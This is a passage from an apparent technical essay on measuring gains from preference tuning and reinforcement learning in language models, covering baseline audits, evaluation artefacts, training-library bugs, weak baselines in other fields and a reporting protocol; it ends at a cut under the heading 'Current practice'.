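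| Model | Average before preference tuning | Gain from preference tuning | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 60.6 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 72.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 77.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 62.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 41.3 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 50.3 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 49.3 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 55.3 | 5.9 | 3.1 |

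Preference tuning raised the average score in every case, but models that started lower did not consistently gain more. Of the two 7B Olmo models, the weaker one gained more. DPO raised the Instruct model's MATH score from 65.1% to 79.6% but lowered the Think model's from 94.4% to 92.4%. Part of the Instruct model's gain may come from longer answers, which Ettinger and colleagues found useful on reasoning tasks. However, the 32B Instruct model gained more than the 7B one despite starting higher, and the larger Apertus model gained slightly more than the smaller one.

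*EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another open model, shows a similar pattern on three tests. The model's preference stage used APO, a relative of DPO. Scores rose from 50.7 to 57.3 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 73.2 to 75.5 on MMLU-Redux. The AIME 2026 score rose from 53 to 70, but that is a gain of only about five problems out of 30.

### How developers' choices affect these gains

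Developers often train on data aimed at the skills they later measure. Lambert and colleagues generated instructions covering 25 kinds of constraint that IFEval tests, and DPO then raised the 8B model's IFEval score by 8.3 points. They also chose the final 8B checkpoint by its scores on MATH and IFEval. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, summarizes each training stage by the change in score on the benchmarks that stage targets.

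Trying many versions and keeping the best can also inflate a gain. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the developers compared nine hand-made mixtures of preference prompts, as well as different learning rates and dataset sizes. If the nine mixtures were equally good and each average score had random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best score would be about 0.7 points too high. This error is small compared with the 7.4-point gain at 7B. The developers had also picked the best of several SFT models, which inflated the starting score and so lowered the measured gain.

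A more serious problem is that a recipe may work only for the model it was developed on. Developers who know that DPO comes next have little reason to make the SFT model a good chat model by itself. After SFT, Tülu 3 8B had a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 12.4%, compared with 24.2% for Meta's chat version of the same pretrained model. DPO can therefore still produce an easy gain after a thorough SFT stage.

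Unsuccessful stages are also less likely to appear in a final recipe. Preference tuning can fail on a strong model. For example, DPO slightly lowered Qwen2-7B-Instruct's Arena-Hard score. Ettinger and colleagues note that most recent projects building reasoning models left out preference tuning, though some may have tried it without success and others may never have tested it.

Xu and colleagues kept six tests out of all decisions about which checkpoints to use. DPO's average gain on these tests was 2.4 points at 8B and 0.7 at 70B, compared with 5.5 and 5.9 on the development tests. Part of the difference comes from subject matter, since none of the six tests measures chat or safety, where DPO helped most. But the average gains were still 3.7 and 3.9 points on the 12 development tests of knowledge, reasoning, math and multilingual ability in the report's main table.

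The gains from reinforcement learning carried over better to the held-out tests, at 2.0 and 2.5 points. DPO added 1.6 and 2.9 points on the four held-out tests that the developers ran with the models' optional reasoning mode on. Six tests are too few for a precise estimate, especially as the 70B model gained 0.1 points on GSM8K but lost 3.8 on a corrected version of it.

Other evidence makes it unlikely that selection accounts for the whole gain. Geng and colleagues took the pairs of small models that had worked best on Tülu and used them to train a different starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT. Its average rose from 50.0 to 55.0, about the same as with its developers' own preference data. Tülu, the stronger starting model, had gained slightly more from the same pair of small models, 6.2 points.

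### Feedback after SFT on strong answers

These results are hard to reconcile with Sharma and colleagues' finding that feedback adds little when the teacher is as capable as the critic. The Olmo 3 Think model had already learned from strong teachers, and its developers used no critic to build the preference data. They treated the larger model's answer as the better one. DPO still improved the model, whereas SFT on the preferred answers, which is close to the baseline that Sharma and colleagues recommend, made it worse.

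The two findings do agree that better SFT can replace preference tuning while the student still has much to learn from the teacher's answers, but may not be able to after that. Geng and colleagues observe that Tülu's SFT data already included answers written by people and GPT-4o, which may have left little to gain from more imitation. In their tests, DPO with preferred answers from a 3B model improved Tülu more than SFT on answers from a 72B model.

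The quality gap between the two answers in each pair could explain why preference tuning kept working. Sharma and colleagues paired the teacher's answers with those of a student that had just learned to imitate the teacher. In the Olmo 3 ablation, by contrast, the model that wrote the winning answers averaged 83.2 on the ten tests, and the model that wrote the losing answers averaged 35.1. The choice of tests may matter too, because Sharma and colleagues measured only chat quality, while many of Olmo's gains were in math and programming. Training one model on GPT-4's answers and then applying DPO with each kind of pair would help separate these explanations.

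## Audits that found the baseline score was too low

A gain is the difference between two scores, so a mistake that lowers the starting score by ten points adds ten points to the gain. Since 2025, several research groups have rechecked the scores of models that new methods started from or competed against. Some of these baselines were under-measured, meaning the evaluation missed correct answers the model could give. Others were undertrained because of faulty software or badly chosen settings.

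Most of the audits concern RLVR for reasoning, where the training algorithm (usually GRPO) compares several solutions to the same math problem and reinforces those with higher rewards. RLVR is easier to audit than chat training because the problems have definite answers and many teams release their trained models. Its baseline scores are also more likely to be too low, because researchers often apply it to a pretrained model with no SFT, which may solve a problem but fail to write the answer where the scoring program looks for it.

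Preference optimization papers calculate gains by the same subtraction, and researchers in both fields train SFT models with the same software. But parsing errors should matter less in preference optimization, because its methods usually start from a model that learned the chat format during SFT, and a judge model can find an answer anywhere in the text. Chat scores depend more on the choice of judge, as the change of judge on Arena-Hard showed.

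### Seven papers with low starting scores

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including one that trained a model on a single example and three that rewarded a model's own confidence. They compared each paper's score for its starting model with the developer's official score or another group's standardized evaluation, without rerunning any experiments. Most of the papers had reported much lower starting scores. In several cases, the model's score after reinforcement learning was below the starting model's properly measured score. They suspected that the low starting scores came from unsuitable prompts, sampling temperatures and output limits, and from programs that failed to recognize correct answers.

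Their first case was *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model pretrained with an emphasis on mathematics, using several deliberately poor rewards. The paper reported a starting score of about 49% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but the standardized evaluation had measured 64.3% for the same model. The table shows how the gains would change with 64.3% as the starting score.

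| Training signal | Reported gain | Implied final score | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 77.8 | 13.5 |
| Majority vote among the model's own answers | 26.5 | 75.5 | 11.2 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 73.6 | 9.3 |
| A single training example | 24.4 | 73.4 | 9.1 |
| Random rewards | 21.4 | 70.4 | 6.1 |
| Correct format only | 16.4 | 65.4 | 1.1 |

The higher starting score reduces every gain by about 15 points. The ranking of the rewards stays the same, but the poor rewards look much worse relative to the correct one. Random rewards originally produced 74% of the gain from correct answers, and with the higher starting score they produce 45%. The format reward's share falls from 57% to 8%.

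One reader of the essay objected that this calculation mixes two evaluations. A better test harness might add 15 points to every model's score, trained or untrained, which would leave the original gains intact. Only testing both models in the same harness could settle the matter. The essayists agreed that this would be ideal but replied that, to their knowledge, the trained models had not been released. They also doubted that reinforcement learning had improved the model's reasoning if different inference settings could produce the higher score. The reader came to see the essay as showing that the papers' claims had too little evidence, not that they were false.

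Later experiments suggest that a better harness would have helped one model more than the other. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on MATH-500 with and without the official chat template, the fixed text that marks the user's and assistant's turns.

| Model | With template | Without template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pretrained | 50.6 | 72.2 |
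| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained | 40.0 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B Instruct | 82.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 72.2 | 72.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 38.8 | 43.6 |

Removing the template added 21.6 points to the score of pretrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, almost exactly as much as random rewards had added. It added at most 1.4 points to the two Qwen Instruct models, which had already learned the template. A model trained with the template through RLVR would probably also gain little from its removal. Wu and colleagues repeated the training and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gains largely brought it up to the score it could already reach without the template. A direct test would also run the trained model without the template.

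Even a meaningless prompt can produce much of the improvement. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the team that ran the random-reward experiments, reports that LaTeX placeholder text improved the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance by 19.4%, more than any existing prompt did.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reported the standardized score of 64.3% and also tested three released models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. These scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, which is 12.2 to 15.1 points above the starting model under the same evaluation. Reinforcement learning with correct rewards therefore improved this model, but by about half as much as the 49% starting score suggested.

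### Misplaced and unfinished answers

A scoring program may credit only one of two models that give the same answer. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from a question about a runner's average speed. The pretrained Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version trained with RLVR wrote the letter B inside the LaTeX box that math datasets use to mark final answers. A program that reads only boxed answers marked the trained model correct and the pretrained model wrong.

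On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, a scoring program that did not read answers stated in the text measured a gain of 30.6 points. A second program that also read those answers measured a gain of 9.8 points from the same outputs. Lyu repeated this comparison for four pairs of starting and trained models with seven billion weights, using scoring programs from public code. On three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the original gain came from where the models wrote their answers. When language models replaced the second program in reading the responses, the figure was 77%.

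In a pair of models with 32 billion weights, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain. The starting model in that pair already boxed its answers when asked to. One pair is not enough to tell whether size, the pretrained model or the training recipe explains the smaller share. Lyu also used new prompts, so the 82% is not an estimate for any published result. On math tests, the starting models already boxed almost all the answers that the second program could read, so answers outside the box probably explain little of the gap on MATH-500.

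Format had a similar effect on the 3B starting model in Li's comparison of training methods. A trained model's score can also rise because it attempts questions it used to decline. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes scores that rose this way while accuracy barely changed on the questions that both the starting and trained models attempted.

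Reasoning models can also run out of space. They may write thousands of tokens before answering, and evaluations usually cut them off at a fixed limit. Let $f$ be the share of responses that finish in time and $q$ the accuracy of the finished ones, so that the score is $fq$. If the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the model before and after training, the gain splits into

$$f_1q_1 - f_0q_0 = (f_1 - f_0)\,q_1 + f_0\,(q_1 - q_0)$$

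The first term is the gain from finishing more often, and the second is the gain from being right more often when the model does finish. Suppose a model finishes half its responses and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 40%. After training, it finishes 75% and gets 84% of those right, for a score of 63%. Finishing more often then accounts for 21 of the 23 points gained.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) applied a version of this split to 20 released models, comparing each with the reasoning model it was trained from. Under limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in how often the models finished accounted for 82% of the change in score on physics and math problems. To test whether the starting models could solve these problems, Yang selected those where the trained model had finished more often and scored higher under the 4,000-token limit. With up to 64,000 tokens, the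 starting models' score on these problems rose from 44% to 80%, compared with the trained models' 68% under the 4,000-token limit. On problems selected at 8,000 tokens, the starting models' score rose from 38% to 59%, below the trained models' 65%.

Shorter reasoning helps someone who is limited to 4,000 tokens per answer, but it is not the same as better reasoning. Sixteen of the 20 models had been trained with length limits that their starting models rarely hit. On physics, those 16 gained an average of 3.2 points from being right more often and 0.2 points from finishing more often.

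### Thirty questions and a single run

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so each correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much scores on such tests vary for reasons unrelated to training. Changing the sampling temperature shifted scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computer clusters shifted them by up to eight.

"A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning" retested models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning, averaging ten runs of the AIME 2024 math test for each. The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, is a small model that DeepSeek trained on the reasoning of a much larger one. It scored 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Three Open-RS models trained from it scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, although their developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several math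 tests. DeepScaleR improved clearly, to 37.0%.

A team that ran the starting model and DeepScaleR only once each would have had a standard error of about eight points on the gain, as large as the gain. With ten runs each, it would have been about 2.6 points. Random variation is as likely to raise a starting score as to lower it, so it doesn't inflate gains on average. Published gains can still be too large if researchers are more likely to write up a method when the starting model scored low by chance.

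These retests also provide some evidence that weaker starting models gain more. On MATH-500, reinforcement learning added 12.2 to 15.1 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 64.3%. The small DeepSeek model started at 84.9%, and none of the models trained from it gained more than 3.0 points. In log-odds, the largest gains were 0.76 for the Qwen model and 0.26 for the DeepSeek model, so the 100% ceiling doesn't fully explain the difference. But the models and training recipes also differed. Qwen's Instruct version of the math model scored 82.9%, more than any of the three models that were trained with reinforcement learning from the pretrained version.

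On AIME 2024, the three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 2.0 to 10.0 points higher than the starting model. But on the newer AIME 2025, the differences ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 2.0. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to older benchmarks.

### Recovering an ability the model already has

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so they can't teach a model new mathematics. They might still improve its score by changing how often it uses abilities it already has.

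Suppose a model solves 80% of problems when it reasons in one style and 30% in another. If it uses each style half the time, it scores 55%. Training it to use the better style 90% of the time raises the score to 75%, although the model is no better at either style. A well-chosen prompt might have had the same effect. In the earlier notation, this improvement is part of the common gain $C(S)$, which a simple control can also produce, so little of it should be credited to the training method.

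*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards to the way GRPO limits changes in token probabilities. To keep training stable, GRPO stops encouraging a change once it exceeds a set fraction of the token's starting probability, such as 20%. A token that starts at 90% can reach the lower limit of 72% but not the upper limit of 108%. The limits therefore hold back some decreases in its probability but no increases, so random rewards can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, already tended to reason in computer code.

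Oertell, Zhan and colleagues observed a similar drift in a toy problem with two equally good options. GRPO favored the option the starting model already preferred, while the simpler REINFORCE behaved as expected.

Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that this bias is too small to explain the gains. In their account, a stronger model writes fewer wrong solutions, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. They expect some benefit even on problems the model has never seen.

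The model might also have memorized the test. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and checked how often the models completed the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen completed no problems from the two newest tests, which appeared after its release. These results are strong evidence that its pretraining data included many of the older problems. That would also explain why, in Wu and colleagues' experiments, random rewards raised Qwen's MATH-500 score but barely improved or even lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B Instruct.

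To remove the effect of memorization, "Reasoning or Memorization?" used a program that generates new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps. Many answers were long decimals that a model would almost never match exactly, so the reward ranged from 0 to 1 depending on how close the answer was. The paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 5-step and 10-step problems. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

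Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards help Qwen retrieve memorized solutions. They also found, consistent with this, that the model's responses changed less during training on MATH-500 than on the new arithmetic. But long arithmetic differs from competition math in more than novelty. A habit of reasoning in code might help with only one of them, so the experiment doesn't rule out every explanation based on existing skills.

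In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains from random rewards on newly generated problems, so memorization can't explain all gains from such rewards. They used two checkpoints of the Allen Institute's OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after its developers had switched to a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. They trained each checkpoint 16 times on each of two sets of stored solutions, using the same solutions and the same random rewards for both checkpoints.

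| Source of the solutions | Checkpoint | Score before | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more on average from both sets, so the quality of the stored solutions can't be the only cause. A paper reporting only its best run would greatly exaggerate the effect, because the best runs are far above the average.

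In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. A slightly later checkpoint rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt still asked it to solve a math problem and show its reasoning. Without that instruction, it never got above 23%. The prompts contained no mathematics to learn, so training must have made existing abilities easier to use.

Two OLMo checkpoints each scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic before training. After training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Models with the same low starting score can therefore differ greatly in usable ability.

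*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards in RLVR, treats the cause of the random-reward gains as an open question because the studies used different models, prompts and limits on updates. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines random rewards alongside other surprising claims, such as that one training example can work as well as a full dataset, and attributes the conflicting results to model–task alignment, or how well the starting model already suits the task. Shao and colleagues themselves warn that large gains on Qwen may not reflect a real improvement in capability and recommend testing new methods on several model families.

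### Two bugs that weakened supervised fine-tuning

A correct evaluation can still understate what a baseline method could achieve if something went wrong in the baseline's training. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech et al., 2026) found such a problem in research on methods that combine SFT and reinforcement learning in a single stage. Their developers had reported that these mixed methods, which start from a pretrained model, beat both SFT alone and the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

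The more harmful bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models across many processors. It affected a common way of saving memory, which works as follows:

1. The software splits each batch of examples into micro-batches small enough for the GPU's memory.
2. For each micro-batch, it computes a gradient, which indicates how to change the weights, and adds it to a running total on the GPU.
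3. The optimizer, the part of the software that updates the weights, runs in the computer's main memory to save space on the GPU. The software therefore has to copy the gradients there.
4. The faulty version copied them only after the first micro-batch, so the optimizer updated the weights without the others.

A bug that entered DeepSpeed in September 2024 kept some training examples from affecting the weights. With eight micro-batches per update, seven eighths of the examples would have no effect, and the software gave no warning. The bug also affected libraries that rely on DeepSpeed, including TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory. Limozin and colleagues submitted a correction, which DeepSpeed's developers have adopted.

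The other bug was in how OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory averaged the loss. SFT should give every token in the example answers equal weight, but these libraries averaged the loss within each small group of examples and then averaged the results. Suppose one group has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The correct average is 1.1, but the faulty calculation gives 1.5, because each token in the small group counts nine times as much as one in the large group. The method came from pretraining software, where every group contains the same number of tokens and the two calculations give the same result.

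Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 math problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, fixing the bugs both separately and together. The averages cover five math tests and MMLU-Pro, with three training runs per version.

| SFT software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Loss averaging corrected | 49.1 |
| Gradient copying corrected | 53.4 |
| Both corrected | 54.0 |
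| verl, a separate library | 53.8 |

Correcting both bugs raised the average by 5.7 points, mostly because of the gradient correction. The corrected version closely matches verl, which has its own SFT code, so it is unlikely to be benefiting from some new error.

Unsuitable training settings had nearly as large an effect. The SFT baseline for SRFT, one of the mixed methods, was trained with a tenth of the usual learning rate and twice the usual batch size. Using software without the bugs, Limozin and colleagues got an average of 48.3 with those settings and 53.8 with the settings from other papers. The better baseline cut SRFT's lead over SFT from 7.6 points to 2.1.

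The gradient bug lowered only the baseline scores because the teams built their mixed methods in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, but trained at least some of the SFT baselines in OpenRLHF or Llama-Factory. One team copied its baseline scores from an earlier paper and so inherited the error. For two of the five mixed methods, the published details are too limited to confirm that the bug affected the baseline.

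The next table compares the five mixed methods with the corrected baselines on math tests. The Qwen average covers six tests and the Llama average five.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 15.6 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 21.5 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 16.2 |
| Corrected SFT | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| Corrected SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 43.7 |

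The corrected sequence beat the best mixed method by 3.8 points on Qwen and 22.2 on Llama. Llama had learned much less mathematics in pretraining, so it rarely solved a problem and reinforcement learning had few successes to build on. SFT raised its success rate on the training problems to about 60% before reinforcement learning began. The Llama margin is less certain because three of the mixed methods' Llama scores come from papers that used a simpler prompt template. On three tests outside mathematics, however, the mixed method SRFT averaged 62.5, compared with 59.9 for the corrected sequence.

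Limozin and colleagues acknowledge that a mixed method might still improve a properly trained SFT model, which none of the papers had tried. Their results undermine the published ranking but don't show that the mixed methods are useless. They also don't reduce those methods' gains over the pretrained model, because the faulty SFT models were used for comparison, not as starting points.

In the corrected sequence, reinforcement learning starts from the SFT model. On the five math tests available for both models, it added 5.4 points to Qwen's average of 57.1 and 9.8 points to Llama's average of 33.9. Llama, the weaker model, also gained more in log-odds (0.41 compared with 0.22). But weak SFT did not make the final model better, since Qwen both started and finished reinforcement learning with a lower reward after the faulty SFT than after the corrected version.

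The same bugs could affect preference optimization, because researchers also use these libraries to train chat models. The gradient bug appeared too late to have affected the original Zephyr model, but it could have weakened later SFT models whose developers used DeepSpeed's memory-saving option. If they then ran DPO with the same option, the bug would have weakened both stages and could have raised or lowered the measured gain.

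## How to report a gain so that the starting model can be judged

Audits find weak baselines only after publication, and only if other researchers recheck the work. Much of this rechecking would be unnecessary if papers reported more about their starting models and the alternatives to the new method. Researchers in several other fields have had the same problem, and their experience suggests what to report.

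### Weak baselines in other fields

The best-known case comes from search-engine research. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) surveys a decade of results on test collections from TREC, an annual evaluation campaign for search systems. A companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), counts 108 papers from 1998 to 2008. Many of them reported significant improvements, but scores on the standard search task showed no upward trend. On one collection, Terrier, a search system anyone could download for free, beat all but four of the results published after its release in 2005.

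Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, think readers have drawn too strong a conclusion from the survey. The survey's graphs combined results for short queries with results for longer, more detailed ones. For short queries alone, published systems beat the TREC record more than once on every collection shown, although many of the baselines were weak.

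They also tested whether a gain on a weak baseline predicts a gain on a strong one. They took 71 sets of search results that research teams had submitted to TREC and applied nine diversification techniques, which reorder results to cover several meanings of a query. One technique, xQuAD, was given exact information about each query's meanings. It significantly improved 18 of the 19 weakest submissions but only one of the 10 strongest. Another, IA-Select, used rougher information from a web directory. It significantly improved five of the 19 weakest and made six of the 10 strongest significantly worse.

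A ceiling doesn't explain this, because the best possible reordering of the same documents scored 24% higher on average than the diversified results, and strong submissions also had room to improve. Testing on many weak baselines didn't help much. Even when a technique improved at least three quarters of them, Kharazmi and colleagues could predict only that it probably wouldn't harm a strong one.

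Unequal tuning was the main concern in research on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images by trying to fool a second network. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven GAN losses on four image datasets, using nearly the same network design. They tried 100 random combinations of settings for each loss on each dataset, then retrained with the best one 50 times. With enough tuning, most losses reached similar scores, and a worse loss could beat a better one if it was tuned more.

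"Are GANs Created Equal?" found no evidence that any loss consistently beat the original non-saturating one. In its results table, however, the Wasserstein GAN had a better average score than the original loss on all four datasets, although its lead on one was negligible. On a dataset of faces, its error score was 41.3, compared with 55.0 for the original loss, and the standard deviations across reruns were only about 3. Equal tuning can therefore remove most of the claimed progress in a field and still leave some real differences.

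The closest parallel to a weak starting model comes from metric learning, which trains networks to give similar images similar representations. Researchers usually start from a network that has already learned to classify images. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that papers had compared methods built on different networks. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 ranked a matching bird image first 48.7% of the time and GoogleNet 41.1%. One widely cited paper used ResNet50 for its own method and compared it with methods that used GoogleNet, so its method started several points ahead.

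Many papers had also copied their baseline scores from a 2016 paper whose versions of two classic losses used only a small part of the information in each batch. Musgrave and colleagues retrained 13 losses, plus one combined with a method for selecting training examples, from the same starting network. They tuned each on separate validation data and averaged ten final runs. The contrastive loss from 2006 scored highest on birds, at 68.1% by the same measure. It trailed the best newer loss by 3.7 points on cars and 3.1 on products. Both gaps are well outside the confidence intervals, but many papers had claimed to more than double the contrastive loss's accuracy.

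A reported gain can depend on the test setting even when the baseline is well tuned. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights during training. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best speedup was 1.4 times, and it fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion weights. At that size, AdamW averaged 67.2 on a set of language tests, and Muon, one of the best new optimizers, averaged 67.0.

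Wen and colleagues project that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with seven billion weights. That is much larger than any model they tested, and the developers of Kimi K2, which is far larger still, chose a variant of Muon. A concurrent benchmark also ranked the optimizers differently, which Wen and colleagues attribute largely to its smaller batches. Still, they showed separately that poor tuning exaggerated the new optimizers' advantage and that the real advantage was smaller in larger models. Papers on alignment methods can easily confuse these two problems.

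### A reporting protocol

The table lists what a paper on a new preference method could report and which problem each item would reveal.

| What to report | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Results from at least one weak and one strong starting model, with preference data built the same way | The method mainly repairs a weak model |
| Tuned SFT on the preferred answers | The gain comes from good example answers, not from comparing answers |
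| Plain DPO, tuned as thoroughly as the new method | The lead comes from better settings |
| The starting model with a better prompt | The model only lacked simple things such as a clean ending |
| Best-of-n sampling from the starting model | Training only makes the model's existing good answers more common |
| The starting model's official score next to the measured one | The evaluation missed correct answers |
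| Several training runs, with intervals | The gain is mostly luck |
| A correction for the number of methods tested | One of many methods won by chance |
| Gains in both points and log-odds | The conclusion depends on the scale |
| Checkpoints and raw outputs | Any error that nobody thought to check for |

The two starting models should ideally come from the same pretrained model and differ only in their SFT. Researchers can then train both on identical preference pairs, which isolates the effect of the starting model. Or they can have each model write its own answers and rank them with the same judge. This is closer to what a developer would do, but it also changes the quality of the pairs. Doing both would show how much the pairs affect the result.

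Researchers shouldn't assume that a stronger starting model will gain less. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested a two-part preference method on seven base models and three mathematical benchmarks, and the stronger models gained more points. A paper that tested only weak models would have understated that method's benefit.

The learning rate for SFT on the preferred answers needs its own search. A badly chosen rate can leave the model worse than it started, and then almost any method will beat this baseline. It also helps to train the SFT baseline once with a second software library. Limozin and colleagues recommend this check because the bugs they found produced no warning, and an independent implementation revealed them.

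Equal tuning means giving each method the same number of trial runs, because the best settings differ between methods. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, for example, the best weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small) was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW. Lucic and colleagues suggest reporting the best score each method can be expected to reach after a given number of trials. Researchers can estimate this from runs they already have by repeatedly drawing, say, ten of them at random and recording the best score each time. A method that scores highest only after 80 trials is less attractive than one that does almost as well after five.

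The prompts used to choose settings and checkpoints must be different from those used to report results. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured how much using the same questions for both inflates the reported gain. For each of 75 training runs, it repeatedly split the test questions in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 percentage points better on the half used to choose it but only 0.05 points better on the other half.

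Best-of-n sampling needs a reward model to pick the best answer, ideally the one that ranked the training pairs. If the rewards of the starting model's answers to a prompt are normally distributed, the best of 16 answers averages about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. A trained model that can't match this may still be useful, because it needs only one answer per prompt. But the comparison shows how much of the improvement the starting model could already achieve with best-of-n sampling.

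Repeated evaluation and repeated training measure different kinds of noise. For small tests with sampled answers, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluations of each checkpoint. They also suggest finding the best sampling temperature for each model, since one fixed temperature can favor either the starting model or the trained one. To measure how much results vary between training runs, Limozin and colleagues repeated both SFT and reinforcement learning with three different random seeds. Researchers should also confirm that changing the seed changes the run, because Li found a bug that had made supposedly different runs identical.

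A correction for multiple comparisons matters whenever a paper tests many variants. If 19 methods were all exactly as good as DPO and the tests were independent, there would be a 62% chance that at least one looked significantly different at the usual 5% level. Li guarded against this by dividing the 5% level by 19, to about 0.26%, though detecting a real improvement then takes more runs.

### Comparing leads on two starting models

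Researchers who test two starting models can still draw the wrong conclusion from the results. Suppose a new method and DPO have the following win rates, each with a standard error of 1.5 points.

| Starting model | DPO | New method | Lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 18.0 | 22.0 | 4.0 | −0.2 to 8.2 |
| Strong | 40.0 | 40.5 | 0.5 | −3.7 to 4.7 |

It looks as if the method's advantage nearly disappears on the strong model. The right quantity to test is the difference between the two leads, which is 4.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 points. It depends on four scores, so if their errors are independent, its standard error is

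$$\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1.5^2 + 1.5^2 + 1.5^2} = 3.0$$

The 95% interval runs from −2.4 to 9.4 points, so the data are compatible with a lead that shrinks a lot on the strong model, stays the same or grows somewhat. Converting the scores to log-odds doesn't settle whether the lead shrinks. The leads become 0.25 and 0.02, and their difference of 0.23 has a standard error of about 0.16.

A common mistake is to test each lead separately. If the standard errors were 1.4 instead of 1.5, the lead on the weak model would be just significant and the lead on the strong model would not be. An author might then write that the method helps only weak models, although the difference between the leads would still be far from significant.

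If the true difference were 3.5 points and all the error came from variation between training runs, the researchers would need about six times as many runs for an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing the two methods prompt by prompt would take less compute and would cancel the errors they share. The 3.5-point difference would become significant if the correlation between the two methods' scores on each starting model were above about 0.65.

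Even then, the result would apply only to these two checkpoints, which may differ in more than strength. A general claim about weak and strong models would require testing several of each.

### Current practice

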